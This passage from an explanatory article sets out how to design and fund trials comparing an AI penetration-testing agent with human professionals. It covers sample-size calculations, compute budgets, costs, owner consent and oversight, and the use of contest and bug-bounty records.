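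The trial should also test the agent on several budgets, such as one copy for one hour, one copy for ten hours, and as many copies as the professional's fee would buy. If one copy does as well as the professional in ten hours, scale can't explain the result. If the agent catches up only when the researchers spend the professional's whole fee on copies, its advantage is that many copies can be run cheaply.

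### How many targets the trial needs

Suppose the agent finds a flaw in 40% of applications and professionals in 30%. If each side searches its own random sample, the number of applications per side is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two find rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. For rates of 40% and 30%, n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 350. Smaller differences need far larger trials:

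| Find rates | Targets per side |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | about 80 |
| 40% and 30% | about 350 |
| 40% and 35% | about 1,470 |

With only 50 targets per side, a trial would miss the difference between 40% and 30% more than four times out of five.

A trial can need fewer applications if both sides search copies of the same ones, because only applications where one side succeeds and the other fails help to show which is better. Suppose both find a flaw in 20% of applications, the agent alone in another 20%, and the professional alone in 10%. The trial then needs about 230 applications. With the same success rates but unrelated results, it would need about 360.

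The number of professionals also matters. If ten people search 35 applications each, one unusually good tester affects 35 results. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, those 350 searches give only about as much information as 130 independent ones. Dividing the searches among 70 people, with five applications each, raises that figure to about 290.

### Cost and consent

Lin and colleagues paid $2,000 for ten hours of human work. At that rate, 350 ten-hour human searches would cost $700,000. The same number of ten-hour runs with the cheaper version of ARTEMIS would cost about $64,000. If each of these 700 searches produced five reports, and each report took half an hour to check, reviewers would need 1,750 hours to check all 3,500 reports.

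This is too much for most university groups, but Microsoft paid nearly 30 times as much in bug bounties in one year. Two-hour searches would cut the human cost to $140,000, but they would provide little evidence of who finds more in ten hours. Money from AI companies or bounty platforms could help, provided the sponsor can't choose the targets or hold back the results.

The owners of live systems must consent to testing. Even an ordinary network scan can slow or disable a service. Lin and colleagues worked under the university's disclosure policy, which gave participants legal protection and forbade destructive actions. The researcher watching each agent could stop it by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. A member of the university's IT staff also monitored the network. The researchers saw no unsafe or out-of-scope activity.

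Requiring consent also affects the sample. Owners who consent may have better security than those who refuse, or more interest in having their flaws found, so the results would apply only to organisations like theirs. Researchers can avoid asking website owners by running open-source applications on their own servers, as Carettoni and Trummer's random draw suggests. But the code may have been in the models' training data, and volunteer maintainers would still have to deal with the flaws the trial uncovered.

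### When no trial is possible

Researchers could answer some of the same questions from public records if platforms released more of them. Organisers of hacking and programming contests already know which problems each team failed to solve. They can rate each problem as easy, medium or hard by the share of other teams that solved it, then publish an agent's results and number of attempts at each level. These results still wouldn't separate skill from parallel work unless entrants also reported how many copies of the agent they ran.

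Bug-bounty platforms could compare competitors on the same programme over the same months. Suppose other researchers reported 50 valid flaws, of which an agent also found 20 and an expert 10. The agent found 40% of those flaws and the expert 20%, regardless of who reported each one first. The comparison is rough because the agent may have searched for the whole period and the expert for one weekend.

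Outsiders who can't see a platform's records depend on what vendors choose to disclose. FireCompass published the outcomes of its agent's reports and its monthly budget, which is more than many of its competitors have published. To estimate a find rate and judge how much scale and human help contributed to it, readers would also need vendors to publish the number of targets searched, the attempts on each, the staff hours, and the number of findings staff removed before submission.
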